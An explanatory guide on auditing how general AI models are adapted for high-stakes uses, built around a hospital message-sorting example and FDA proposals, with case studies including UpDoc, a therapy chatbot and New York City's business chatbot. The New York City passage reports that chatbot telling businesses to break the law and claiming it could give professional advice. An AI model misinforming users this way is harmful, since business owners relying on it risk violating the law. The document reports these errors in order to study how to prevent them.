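# How to Measure Whether a General AI Model Has Been Adequately Adapted to a High-Stakes Use

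## What adapting a general model involves, and who is responsible for it

A general AI model, also called a foundation model, is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model behind popular chatbots. Hospitals, law firms, banks and public agencies mostly use products built on such a model, such as a tool that drafts clinical notes or ranks job applicants. Adaptation means fitting the general model to a particular use. It includes further training, written instructions, document search, links to other software, safety filters and the design of the screen where people read the result. When a mistake can damage people's health or make them lose a job or their savings, an auditor or regulator needs a way to test whether the adaptation was good enough.

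Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 written messages from patients on a working day, and 80 of them need attention within the hour. The hospital buys a message sorter that labels each message "urgent" or "routine". A small software company builds the sorter on a language model it rents from a large AI developer. A nurse reads the urgent queue at once and the routine queue by the next day. The proportion of urgent messages is realistic. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), physicians read 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, and judged 165 of them (8.2%) hazardous.

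### The layers of adaptation

Fine-tuning, the deepest form of adaptation, continues an existing model's training on a smaller set of examples. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The maker of the message sorter could fine-tune on old messages that nurses have labelled. The gain can be large. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a small fine-tuned model scored 0.81 at judging urgency, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels, while a general model given only instructions scored 0.295. But all the test messages were synthetic, so the comparison doesn't show how either model would do with real patients. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the examples don't cover.

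Many products use a general model without training it further. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) analyse one such system, which uses another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists.

In such products, much of the adaptation is in the system prompt, which the software places before every user's input. It sets the task, the categories and the rule for doubtful cases, and the maker can rewrite it in a minute. Its effect depends on the model. Basu and colleagues used one prompt to instruct three general models to put patient safety first and to escalate when in doubt. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded. Of the same 2,000 messages, GPT-5.5 flagged 305, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 286 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 13.

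With retrieval, the software searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the incoming message and adds them to the model's input, so that the answer can draw on sources such as the hospital's own protocols as well as on what the model retained from training. This can correct factual errors, but it can also introduce an outdated protocol or a passage that only looks relevant. Basu and colleagues measured the effect of one such search step, which gave each model eight similar messages from a collection of 1,280 physician-labelled messages. They tested it on 41 cases scripted by physicians, 27 of them hazardous, and on the 2,000 real messages.

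| Hazards found | Scripted, prompt only | Scripted, with retrieval | Real, prompt only | Real, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 of 27 | 27 of 27 | 49 of 165 | 36 of 165 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 27 | 27 of 27 | 53 of 165 | 43 of 165 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 27 | 20 of 27 | 3 of 165 | 4 of 165 |

Retrieval looked like a clear improvement on the scripted cases, but on the real messages two of the three models found fewer hazards with it than without it. Those drops are modest for a sample of 165, so the firmer finding is that the gain did not carry over. The study's explanation is that the scripted cases resembled the labelled examples, while the colloquial wording of real messages led retrieval to return less useful examples. Some of the authors work for Waymark.

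Tools are functions the model can call, for example to open a patient's record, book an appointment or page the doctor on duty. With tools, the model can act on a wrong label. Tools also make the product harder to define, because a system that plans its own steps may choose different tools for each case.

Safeguards are the checks around the model: filters on its inputs and outputs, topics the product must refuse, and rules that send doubtful cases to a person. They sometimes block content that users need. A filter that blocks any mention of self-harm may suit a shopping assistant, but in the message sorter it would hide some of the most important messages from the nurse.

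Finally, the interface affects what people do with the output, even when the model is the same. If routine messages sit in a folder that nobody opens before morning, a patient whose message is wrongly labeled routine loses most of a day. If routine messages instead stay further down the same screen, the nurse may catch the error within minutes.

A product's configuration is the exact combination of model version, prompts, documents, tools and settings that users encounter. These layers affect one another, and Neumann and Singh (2026) call the accumulated result a cascade in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. One component adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the combined messages as a crisis, and a model writes a reply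 to match. The moment of stress ends up as a formal report on file, which can happen without any component malfunctioning.

### Who does the work, and what each party can see

The model developer trains the general model and supplies it to others. The product maker turns it into a product for one domain. The using organisation uses that product on real cases. For the message sorter, the model developer is the large AI developer, the product maker is the small software company, and the using organisation is the hospital. One organisation can hold two roles, as when a hospital's own software team builds the tool. "Deployer" here means the product maker and the using organisation together, although some laws define the word more narrowly.

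Neumann and Singh point out that each party generally sees and controls only the part it manages, and that typically none of them can observe the whole. The AI developer knows its training data and its own test results, but may not know that a customer is sorting patients' messages. The software company knows its prompt and its filters, but can only send the model text and receive text back. The hospital can observe the patients, the nurses and the outcomes, but may never have seen the prompt.

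Punzi and colleagues, who worked with the software and compliance teams of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, note that the EU's AI Act makes the maker of a high-risk product responsible for the finished system, while the model developer holds much of the technical information needed to demonstrate compliance. An organisation using the product struggles to oversee it when even the maker lacks this information, and job applicants bear the consequences. The argument rests on legal analysis and a simplified example, so it identifies a weakness but doesn't show how often products fail because of it.

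Freely downloadable models ease the problem only partly. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found documentation too incomplete to trace which earlier model a given one came from. A product maker who starts from an open model can also keep the surrounding software closed. Model cards, the short standard documents that describe a model's purpose, data and limits, pass on some information, but the amount varies.

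The FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, has suggested another remedy, a voluntary, confidential file in which a model developer would describe its model to the agency. A device maker could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorise the model for any device, and the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. Because the file would be confidential, it could inform the regulator without giving the hospital any new information.

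Hospitals also have to report errors back to the maker. If a nurse finds a description of chest pain in the routine queue, the maker's tests missed that error, and the maker won't learn of it unless the hospital records it and passes it on. Who should do this work is in dispute. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the groups believe the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That argument is persuasive for the prompt and the filters, which only the maker can inspect. But errors on a hospital's own patients are discovered in the hospital, regardless of who is legally responsible.

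### Why the general model's scores do not settle the matter

Current audits concentrate on the two ends of the chain. Neumann and Singh surveyed the literature on auditing language models and found two bodies of work. One measures the general model on standard benchmarks, or studies a single component, such as the system prompt, while holding the rest fixed. The other tests finished applications from outside, through user studies or simulated tasks, without examining their components. Few audits look at how the components between model and user affect each other. Benchmarks therefore miss the layers' combined effects, and an outside test can detect a failure without showing which layer caused it or who should fix it. The survey is brief and gives no counts, so it supports a claim about where audits concentrate but not about what share each kind makes up. It recommends adding audits of these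 interactions while keeping the existing kinds.

In August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It outlines an approach under which evaluators would examine "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", rather than the foundation model or any other part alone (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the device's manufacturer must evaluate it even when the model belongs to someone else.

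The paper is not binding, and the FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes no change of policy, sets no expectations about evidence, and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. It consists largely of ideas with questions attached, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported more than 500 comments, with much disagreement among them. Formal policy could take months or years. Covington notes that the FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance documents came years after that.

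The FDA's reasoning is sound even apart from its legal force. A general model's benchmark score is measured without the hospital's prompt, documents, filters or screen, a configuration that no patient will encounter. Results can change a lot even when a test is far closer to the product than a general benchmark is. In the triage results above, Claude Opus 4.7 used the same prompt throughout and found 22 of 27 hazards in the scripted cases but 49 of 165 in the real messages. Scores also go out of date, since updates to the underlying model can change a product, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes. Benchmark scores remain useful for choosing between candidate models and deciding where to look for problems.

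### Adequate fit as a claim that can fail

"Well adapted" is too vague to test. A usable definition of adequate fit is that a given configuration, for a given use and group of people, keeps specified errors below stated limits, and that someone would notice a failure. Evidence can disprove any part of this claim.

For the message sorter, the specified errors might be urgent messages labelled routine and routine messages labelled urgent, with limits of 5% and 20%. On an ordinary day, the tool could miss 4 of the 80 urgent messages and raise 184 false alarms among the other 920 and still meet these limits. The nurse's urgent queue would then hold about 260 messages. The two errors need separate limits because a tool that labelled everything routine would be right 920 times in 1,000 but miss every patient in danger. Testing cannot determine the limits, because they depend on how much harm and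 extra work people are prepared to accept.

"This use" matters because the same software can be adequate for one job and not for another. Basu and colleagues set two targets in advance. To work without a physician, a tool had to reach 0.80 on both sensitivity (the share of hazardous messages that it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless messages that it leaves alone). None of the tools they tried came close. For a tool whose flagged messages would all be checked by clinicians, they required only high sensitivity. A simple statistical classifier reached 0.855, but it sent 729 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician. "These people" matters because error rates measured on one group of patients may not hold for another. The patients in that study averaged about four emergency department visits a year, compared with roughly one for adults on Medicaid nationally, so the results may not apply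 to patients who need emergency care less often.

The last clause, that a failure would be noticed, is the easiest to forget. When the sorter puts an urgent message in the routine queue, nothing visible happens. The patient may go to another hospital, and nobody connects that visit to the misplaced message. Someone has to look for such errors deliberately, for instance by reading a random sample of routine messages every day.

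Two kinds of evidence bear on the claim. Measured results show how often this configuration made which errors on which cases, and records of the deployer's work show who wrote down the intended use, who checked the data, who approved the last change to the prompt, and what happens after a complaint. Careful work does not guarantee a good result. Basu and colleagues used three published frameworks for assuring health AI to build a set of safeguards: a safety prompt, a content filter, retrieval, and a second classifier that had to agree before the system flagged a message. None of the seven versions they tested met the target for unassisted use, and the second classifier made the results worse because requiring its agreement could only remove detections. The safeguards were one team's technical interpretation of documents that are partly about governance, and the content filter had no effect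 in the test. Even so, a reviewer using a checklist could have marked all four safeguards as present.

Good test results are hard to interpret without a record of the work behind them. The same study reports some figures using thresholds that the researchers fixed before the test, and others using thresholds that they chose afterwards on the test messages. They label the second kind an upper bound on what tuning could achieve. The two kinds of figure look alike, so readers need a description of the procedure to know which kind predicts performance on new patients. A test result also applies only to the configuration tested. If the AI developer replaces its model the following month, the hospital is protected only by whatever arrangement the deployer made to find out about the change.

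## Stating the intended use, the risks and the pass marks

Someone has to define "urgent" before anyone can count how often the message sorter labels an urgent message "routine". Before the first test, the deployer has to write down what the tool is for, what it must not do, who will use it and who will supervise it. The deployer also has to list the ways the tool could hurt someone and set a limit, called an acceptance criterion or pass mark, for each kind of error.

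### The intended-use statement

A bad statement for the sorter might read:

> The assistant uses advanced AI to help care teams manage patient messages quickly and safely. It does not provide medical advice.

No test result could contradict this. The description would fit a tool that labels messages, one that drafts replies and one that sends them without a nurse's involvement, and it gives no measure of "safely". A better statement is longer and duller:

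> The sorter labels English messages that adult patients send through the hospital's portal as "urgent" (a nurse should read the message within the hour) or "routine". Nurses use the labels to decide what to read first, and a nurse reads every message, the routine ones by the end of the next day. The sorter does not reply to patients, give advice or close a message. The hospital must not use it for messages about children, for messages in other languages, or when no nurse is on duty. Messages outside these limits go to the urgent queue without a label.

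A tester can work from the second version by collecting English messages from adult patients and having clinicians label them by the one-hour rule. Good results on messages about children would not be evidence that the model is fit for this use. The tester can also send a message in Spanish to see whether it reaches a nurse, since an exclusion stated only in the manual won't stop patients from writing in Spanish.

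For medical devices, the FDA separates the intended use from the indications for use. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for a committee of outside advisers, defines the first as the device's purpose or function and the second as the patients and conditions it will treat. At a 2024 meeting, the committee wanted makers of generative AI devices to describe the specific use cases, the care setting, the plans for human involvement and the skills users need.

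Under US rules, a product's intended use is the "objective intent" of the people responsible for its labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from the product's design and how they distribute it, as well as from their claims. A company that builds a chatbot to diagnose depression could therefore be selling a medical device even if the company denies it on its website.

### The FDA's risk grid

Once the use is clear, the deployer can ask how much harm the tool could do. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA suggested assessing this on a grid with two axes. The first axis is how independently a function acts, and it has four levels. At the first level, the software gives information without pointing to an action, such as a score for someone's risk of a future heart attack or stroke. At the second, it directs an action, for instance by urging a patient to seek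 emergency care. At the third, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts alone. The second axis is how much harm could result if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, gives the discussion paper's own examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Telling someone whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department, or how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high, although the software only supplies words. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. A wrong antibiotic prescription can do harm, but giving a clot-dissolving drug to the wrong patient can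 cause fatal bleeding.

The sorter's position depends on its intended use. It is fairly low on the first axis because it only changes the order in which nurses read messages, but high on the second because it could miss a heart attack. If the hospital let it text patients that their problem could wait until tomorrow, it would be directing what patients do, and nobody with medical training would see the advice before they did.

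According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. It also asks whether risk is higher when generalists use a tool in a specialist's field. Long conversations are another concern because a chat can begin with general facts about headaches and end, twenty messages later, with an instruction to skip a dose. A tester who tries only single questions would therefore rate the tool's risk too low on the grid.

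Makers often add "talk to your doctor" to such answers. Hall Render reports that, in the FDA's view, this may not make an answer any less directive. An answer that avoids words like "should" and "recommend" can still be directive if it is specific, personal and action-oriented. Suppose an app tells a patient at eleven at night that 14 units of insulin would suit tonight's reading, and adds advice to consult a doctor. The patient can inject that dose right away, but the doctor's office is closed. The added advice does not make the dose more accurate or give the patient a way to check it. A disclaimer could reduce the risk only if people acted on it, and the maker would have to show that they do by observing users.

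The FDA's ten proposed test areas include escalation errors in both directions, so sending everyone to hospital as a precaution counts as a failure. Too little escalation delays care that a patient needs, while too much leads to unnecessary treatment, anxious patients and crowded clinics. Over time, too much escalation also makes people stop trusting the warnings, and a nurse who has opened thirty false alarms in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

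Lenz, writing on the FDA Law Blog, compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this comparison, independence takes the place of probability, because a mistake is more likely to reach the patient when nobody is checking. This is a rough substitute, since an error-prone tool with a tired supervisor could cause more harm than an independent tool that is almost never wrong. The deployer still has to estimate how often the tool will make errors.

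Covington raises a more practical objection. The FDA suggests that the amount of evidence could rise with the risk, but it does not describe how much testing or monitoring would be needed in any region of the grid. It also does not explain which generative AI functions count as medical devices, or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk), which already govern how a device reaches the US market. A company can therefore place its product on the grid and still not know whether it needs a review of old records or a clinical trial. Deployers can use the grid to rank their functions by risk, but for now it gives auditors no standard for judging whether the evidence is enough.

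### Deriving the pass marks

Device makers normally derive their acceptance criteria from design inputs, the written requirements that a device has to meet. Lenz's main objection is that the FDA's paper never explains how to write these inputs for generative AI, which the FDA acknowledges gives varied outputs and may change continuously. Lenz says this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk and testing. The objection is strong, because a pass mark is arbitrary unless it is based on a requirement.

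For a narrow tool like the sorter, part of the derivation is simple arithmetic. A nurse must read every urgent message within the hour. If the hospital can give the urgent queue eight hours of nursing time a day and each message takes a minute and a half, the nurses can handle 320 messages a day. About 80 of them will be truly urgent, which leaves time for 240 false alarms, or 26% of the 920 routine messages. The limit used earlier is lower, at 20%, because messages don't arrive evenly and the nurses need some slack for busy hours.

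The hospital cannot calculate the limit on missed urgent messages this way. At the 5% used earlier, the sorter would miss 1,000 urgent messages in a year of 250 working days. Knowing what share of urgent messages nurses overlook without the tool would help the hospital judge whether that is tolerable. A 5% miss rate is an improvement if nurses overlook 10%, but worse if they overlook only 2%. The hospital could also set a stricter limit for messages about chest pain or suicide, because an average over all urgent messages can hide repeated failures on the most dangerous ones.

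Free text is harder to score because two good replies to the same patient may have hardly a sentence in common, so there is no single right answer to compare them with. The FDA suggests two possible comparators: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or a clinician of median performance in ordinary practice.

The choice of pass mark can determine whether a product passes. For example, a panel testing a tool that drafts replies to patients might agree what a safe reply to each of 100 messages must contain. Five practising clinicians also reply to every message, and they meet the panel's requirements on 70, 78, 84, 90 and 95 messages. A tool that meets them on 86 passes if it only has to match the median clinician, who scored 84, but fails if the pass mark is 95.

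If the comparator is the median clinician, the maker can claim that the tool is no worse than ordinary care, but the tool may make as many errors as that clinician, 16 in 100 in this example. The standard also depends on which clinicians take part, since specialists would probably set a higher one than generalists. In addition, a product can repeat the same mistake at every hospital that uses it, whereas a clinician's bad habit affects that clinician's own patients. A deployer who chooses this comparator should therefore set a separate limit on dangerous errors.

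A consensus panel supports the stronger claim that the tool's answers meet the standard of care, and it does not excuse errors because they are common. But experts often disagree about difficult cases. The maker can drop those cases, which leaves the tool untested where patients most need good judgement, or keep them and accept any answer that one panel member would defend, which lowers the standard. The maker should state its choice in the test plan before anyone sees the tool's answers.

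### UpDoc: a narrow use

UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, shows how far a narrow intended use can limit the risk. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281. Patients report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses by typing, talking or chatting, and the app tells them how much insulin to take next.

The intended use limits who can use the app and almost everything it does. The app is available only on prescription, and patients with type 1 diabetes should not use it. A trained clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the blood sugar targets, and the software computes each instruction from those settings. Unless the clinician chooses otherwise, a single adjustment cannot raise or lower the dose by more than 20%. The app does not interpret symptoms. If a patient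 reports a symptom that the clinician's plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The company used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on the market, in this case another insulin calculator called d-Nav. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The evidence was software and cybersecurity tests, and usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. Some pass marks are public because they appear in the company's plan for future changes. Updated software must pass 100% of its automated tests, and readings imported from another source must match manually entered values exactly. Such absolute marks make sense for arithmetic and data transfer, where there is one right answer.

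Neither FDA document mentions a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers from the FDA documents and the company's patents that a conversational layer collects the facts and fixed rules compute the dose. If so, the main danger is that the software records the wrong facts. A patient might say "one-eighteen" and the app might store 180 instead of 118, and the rules would then compute a dose from the wrong reading. The published summaries give no error rate for this step, so outsiders cannot judge the part of the product where a language model would matter most.

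The public record doesn't show whether the clearance covers generative AI. In June 2026 the company announced what it called the first cleared device with patient-facing language models, and the law firm McGuireWoods linked the announcement to the December clearance. But after the FDA's discussion paper came out in August, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI-enabled device. The FDA may not count a product as generative AI-enabled if fixed rules set its doses, or the version it reviewed may not have included a language model.

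UpDoc also shows why Covington's objection matters. Advice on adjusting insulin is one of the FDA's examples of high risk, yet this device reached the market without a clinical study. The FDA cleared it eight months before the grid, based on its similarity to an older product and the clinician's control of the plan. Someone using the grid alone would not have predicted the evidence that the FDA accepted.

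### The therapy chatbot: when the use changes, so does the evidence

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical product, a prescription chatbot that uses a language model to imitate a conversation with a therapist. It would treat major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 and over who were not in therapy. The FDA then widened the intended use step by step and asked what evidence each version would need. The answers below come from the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

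| Intended use | Evidence and safeguards the advisers wanted |
|---|---|
| Prescription, adults with diagnosed depression | Trials with a better comparison than a waiting list and few excluded patients; measures of daily functioning as well as symptoms; the rate of missed safety events; clinician oversight at first |
| Over the counter, same diagnosis | Only for mild depression; evidence as strong as for supervised use; a reliable check of the diagnosis; long-term safety data |
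| Over the counter, chatbot makes the diagnosis | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; proof that it can rule out other illnesses; extensive randomised trials; a way to stop or escalate when unsure |
| Several conditions linked to sadness | A still higher bar; several layers of assessment; validated biological or behavioural markers; close monitoring in real use |
| Prescription, patients aged 21 and under | Large controlled trials in young people, with specialists in their mental health; continuous clinician oversight |

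Every row could describe the same software. Moving from prescription to over-the-counter sale changes a few words on the label, but it removes the clinician who would confirm the diagnosis and might notice the patient getting worse. The maker then has to show that the product can do both jobs itself, or that the patient doesn't need them. In the third row, a trial that proved the chatbot relieves depression would not be enough, because it would not show whether the chatbot can recognise depression. According to Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025), the advisers put particular weight on an assurance that a qualified person would step in during a crisis.

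At the meeting, Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot and tested it in a randomised trial, warned against narrowing the intended use through rules that tie a product to one diagnosis or to a prescription. Many patients have several conditions, and many already use general chatbots that nobody has reviewed. Jacobson also argued that the benchmark should be human performance rather than perfection. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research said that patients who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed a warning to seek it. This applies to the FDA's first scenario, in which the patient has repeatedly refused therapy. A label advising such a patient to seek help is a weak safeguard, so the maker would need to test what patients do when the chatbot refers them to a person.

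The advisers' views do not bind the FDA, and the summary gives no numerical limits, such as an acceptable rate of missed suicide risk. A maker could learn from the meeting what to measure, but would have to work out the pass marks itself.

### New York City's business chatbot

Public agencies can get the intended use wrong as well. In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot, built on Microsoft's AI service, to help business owners follow the city's rules. In its announcement, the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In March 2024 the news sites The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. It answered that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It also answered that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with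 housing vouchers, which is almost always illegal there.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the city kept the chatbot online but added a notice calling it "a beta product" and telling users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. The notice would have contradicted the product's purpose even if the chatbot had answered no, because the city had built it to answer questions about what the law requires, such as whether a shop may refuse cash.

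These were ordinary factual errors, but they got through because the chatbot's scope was poorly defined. "Information for business owners" covers wages, housing, licences and consumer law, and the city seems to have published neither a list of subjects the chatbot could handle reliably nor an acceptable error rate for each. With a list, a lawyer could have written fifty common questions with correct answers and tested the chatbot on them before the launch. The questions would surely have included the minimum wage, which the chatbot also got wrong. Each question would have needed to be asked several times. When reporters twice asked the chatbot a reader's question about withholding rent, using the same words, both answers differed sharply from the one the reader had received.

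According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict the questions the chatbot would take. By January 2026 its page asked visitors to "ask an NYC government question only", which still allowed a very wide range of questions. An audit by the New York City Comptroller (2025) found that the chatbot did not consistently give accurate or reliable information, and that weak oversight and testing had affected the wider online platform it belonged to. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. Smart Cities Dive reported that the state comptroller's separate follow-up audit of the city's use of AI found that the city's technology office had still not finished its requirements for approving AI tools, its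 procedures for monitoring their accuracy or its definition of acceptable use.

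## Auditing the data used to adapt the model

An auditor can use the product's written intended use to decide what data to look for. The message sorter handles English messages from adult patients, so its maker should have English messages from adults, with labels that follow the one-hour rule. The auditor checks whether the maker has such messages, where they came from, and which version of the product was trained on them. The auditor can do this before the product reaches any patient. The audit can give reasons to expect certain errors, but only tests can measure how often those errors happen.

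An audit can start from the detailed list of questions in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a non-binding draft guidance issued in January 2025 on what makers should submit when they seek to market an AI device. The FDA asks for the following information about both training and test data, with a justification wherever the two differ.

| Topic | What the FDA asks device makers to report |
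|---|---|
| Collection | Named sites, dates, the size and limits of each dataset, and the source of any existing records |
| Synthetic data | How the maker generated the data and why they suit the purpose |
| Cleaning | What the maker removed or corrected; test data should get only the processing that the finished device will apply |
| Reference standard (the best available truth about each case) | How the maker established it, how uncertain it is, and how the maker handled unclear cases; if clinicians judged the cases, their number, qualifications and level of disagreement |
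| Labelling | The labellers' expertise and instructions, whether they worked independently, and the plan for correcting wrong labels |
| Independence | How the maker divided the data and kept the test data away from the developers |
| Representativeness | How patients, disease severity, equipment and sites compare with the intended population |
| Storage | Version control and security |
| Pre-trained models | Which data went into the original model and how the maker obtained that model |

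The sorter's maker may be unable to fill in the last row, because it rents its model from a developer that may not disclose its training data. The developer could give this information directly to the FDA under the confidential file scheme that the agency suggested in August 2026. The maker should be able to fill in the other rows, because it chose the rest of the data itself.

### Origin, labels and overlap

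The auditor starts with an inventory of every dataset used to adapt the model. Suppose the maker lists 10,000 labelled messages from two hospitals, dated 2021 to 2023. The auditor picks fifty at random and asks the maker to trace each one to the hospital's original export. If the maker can't trace ten of them, the origin of roughly a fifth of the training set is unknown. The dates matter too, since messages from 2021 would include many questions about Covid vaccines and none about drugs introduced later.

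Labels often record something slightly different from what the product has to predict. A hospital may have derived "urgent" from how quickly a nurse opened each message. A message that nurses overlooked for two days would then count as routine, and the sorter would learn to label similar ones routine. To check for this, clinicians relabel a sample by the one-hour rule without seeing the old labels or each other's answers. Suppose two nurses each mark 80 of 1,000 messages as urgent, but only 60 of their choices coincide. They agree on 96% of all messages, but on only 60 of the 100 that at least one of them marked urgent. Until the hospital settles the other 40, it can't say exactly which messages count toward a 5% limit on missed urgent messages.

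Makers have good reasons to use synthetic messages, because real ones are private and the most dangerous ones are rare. The auditor needs to know how many messages are synthetic, who or what wrote them, and whether anyone compared them with real ones. A simple check is to train a small classifier to tell the two apart. If it succeeds easily, they differ in some way that the sorter could learn to rely on. For example, if a language model wrote most of the urgent examples and none of the routine ones, the sorter might learn to recognise tidy punctuation instead of danger. The FDA gives a similar example in which photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, include a ruler, and a model can learn to detect the ruler instead of the cancer. If the test photographs have the same flaw, the model can score well without recognising melanoma.

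Overlap between training and test data also inflates scores. Suppose a test contains 100 urgent messages and 50 of them are near-copies of training messages, such as follow-ups from the same patient about the same complaint. The sorter catches all 50 near-copies and 46 of the others. Its overall miss rate is 4%, which meets the 5% limit, but its miss rate on new messages is 8%. An auditor can find exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints of the messages, and near-copies with a text-similarity search. Splitting the data by patient, so that no patient's messages appear in both sets, prevents much of this overlap. The FDA goes further and says that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data.

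Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* that AI developers often use "validation" to mean curating data or tuning the model, while the FDA uses it to mean confirming that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. A "validation set" in the maker's files may therefore be data that the developers used to choose between versions, and a score on it would overestimate the model's performance.

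### Comparing the training set with the expected cases

To measure representativeness, the auditor sorts the training set and a sample of expected cases into the same groups, then compares each group's share of the two sets. For the sorter, the sample could be 1,000 messages drawn at random from those the hospital received over the past year, excluding any outside the intended use. The numbers in this example are invented.

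| Subject of message | Training set (10,000) | Expected cases (1,000) | Training share ÷ expected share | Urgent examples in training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions and appointments | 5,500 (55%) | 420 (42%) | 1.31 | 60 |
| Test results and treatment questions | 2,500 (25%) | 220 (22%) | 1.14 | 90 |
| New or worsening symptoms | 1,500 (15%) | 200 (20%) | 0.75 | 510 |
| Recovery after surgery | 400 (4%) | 100 (10%) | 0.40 | 120 |
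| Mental health | 100 (1%) | 60 (6%) | 0.17 | 20 |

One way to summarise the mismatch is to add the differences between the shares and halve the total. The differences are 13, 3, 5, 6 and 5 percentage points, which gives 16, so 16% of the training messages would have to move to another group for the two sets to match. This number is useful for comparing datasets but doesn't show which groups are most underrepresented. Symptoms and mental health both fall short by 5 points, yet the training set has three quarters of the expected share of symptom messages and only a sixth of the expected share of mental health messages. The overall share of urgent messages is 8%, as expected, but only 20 of the 800 urgent examples concern mental health, so the sorter has had few examples from which to learn what a suicidal patient might write.

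The auditor would repeat the comparison for other characteristics, such as age, first language and message length. The FDA says a single collection site is generally not enough to judge representativeness, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation.

A mismatch is sometimes deliberate. The maker may add messages about chest pain because a random sample contains too few for the model to learn from. That is sensible if the maker records it and then adjusts the threshold for "urgent", since a model trained on too many urgent messages tends to label too many messages urgent. The test set should still have realistic proportions, or the maker should reweight the results to reflect them.

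Even a perfect match would not prove that the sorter works. The labels could be wrong in every group, or the groups could leave out a difference that matters, such as colloquial wording, which Basu and colleagues blamed when retrieval stopped helping on real messages. A model can also do badly on cases that its training set covers well. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, an undergraduate thesis by Sivesind and Winje, describes a detector of AI-written text trained on 15,000 examples from Wikipedia introductions and 10,000 from research abstracts. It scored 0.997 out of 1 on Wikipedia text but 0.829 on abstracts, although abstracts made up 40% of its training data. Anyone who looked only at its combined test score of 0.993 would have missed the weakness. Another model, trained only on 20,000 abstracts, scored 0.982 on abstracts.

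### Documents, prompts and feedback

A product's errors can also come from data outside its training set. If the sorter's retrieval collection contains the hospital's old chest pain protocol, the sorter may follow it no matter how good its training set was. So the auditor needs a list of the documents in the collection, with an owner, a start date and a review date for each.

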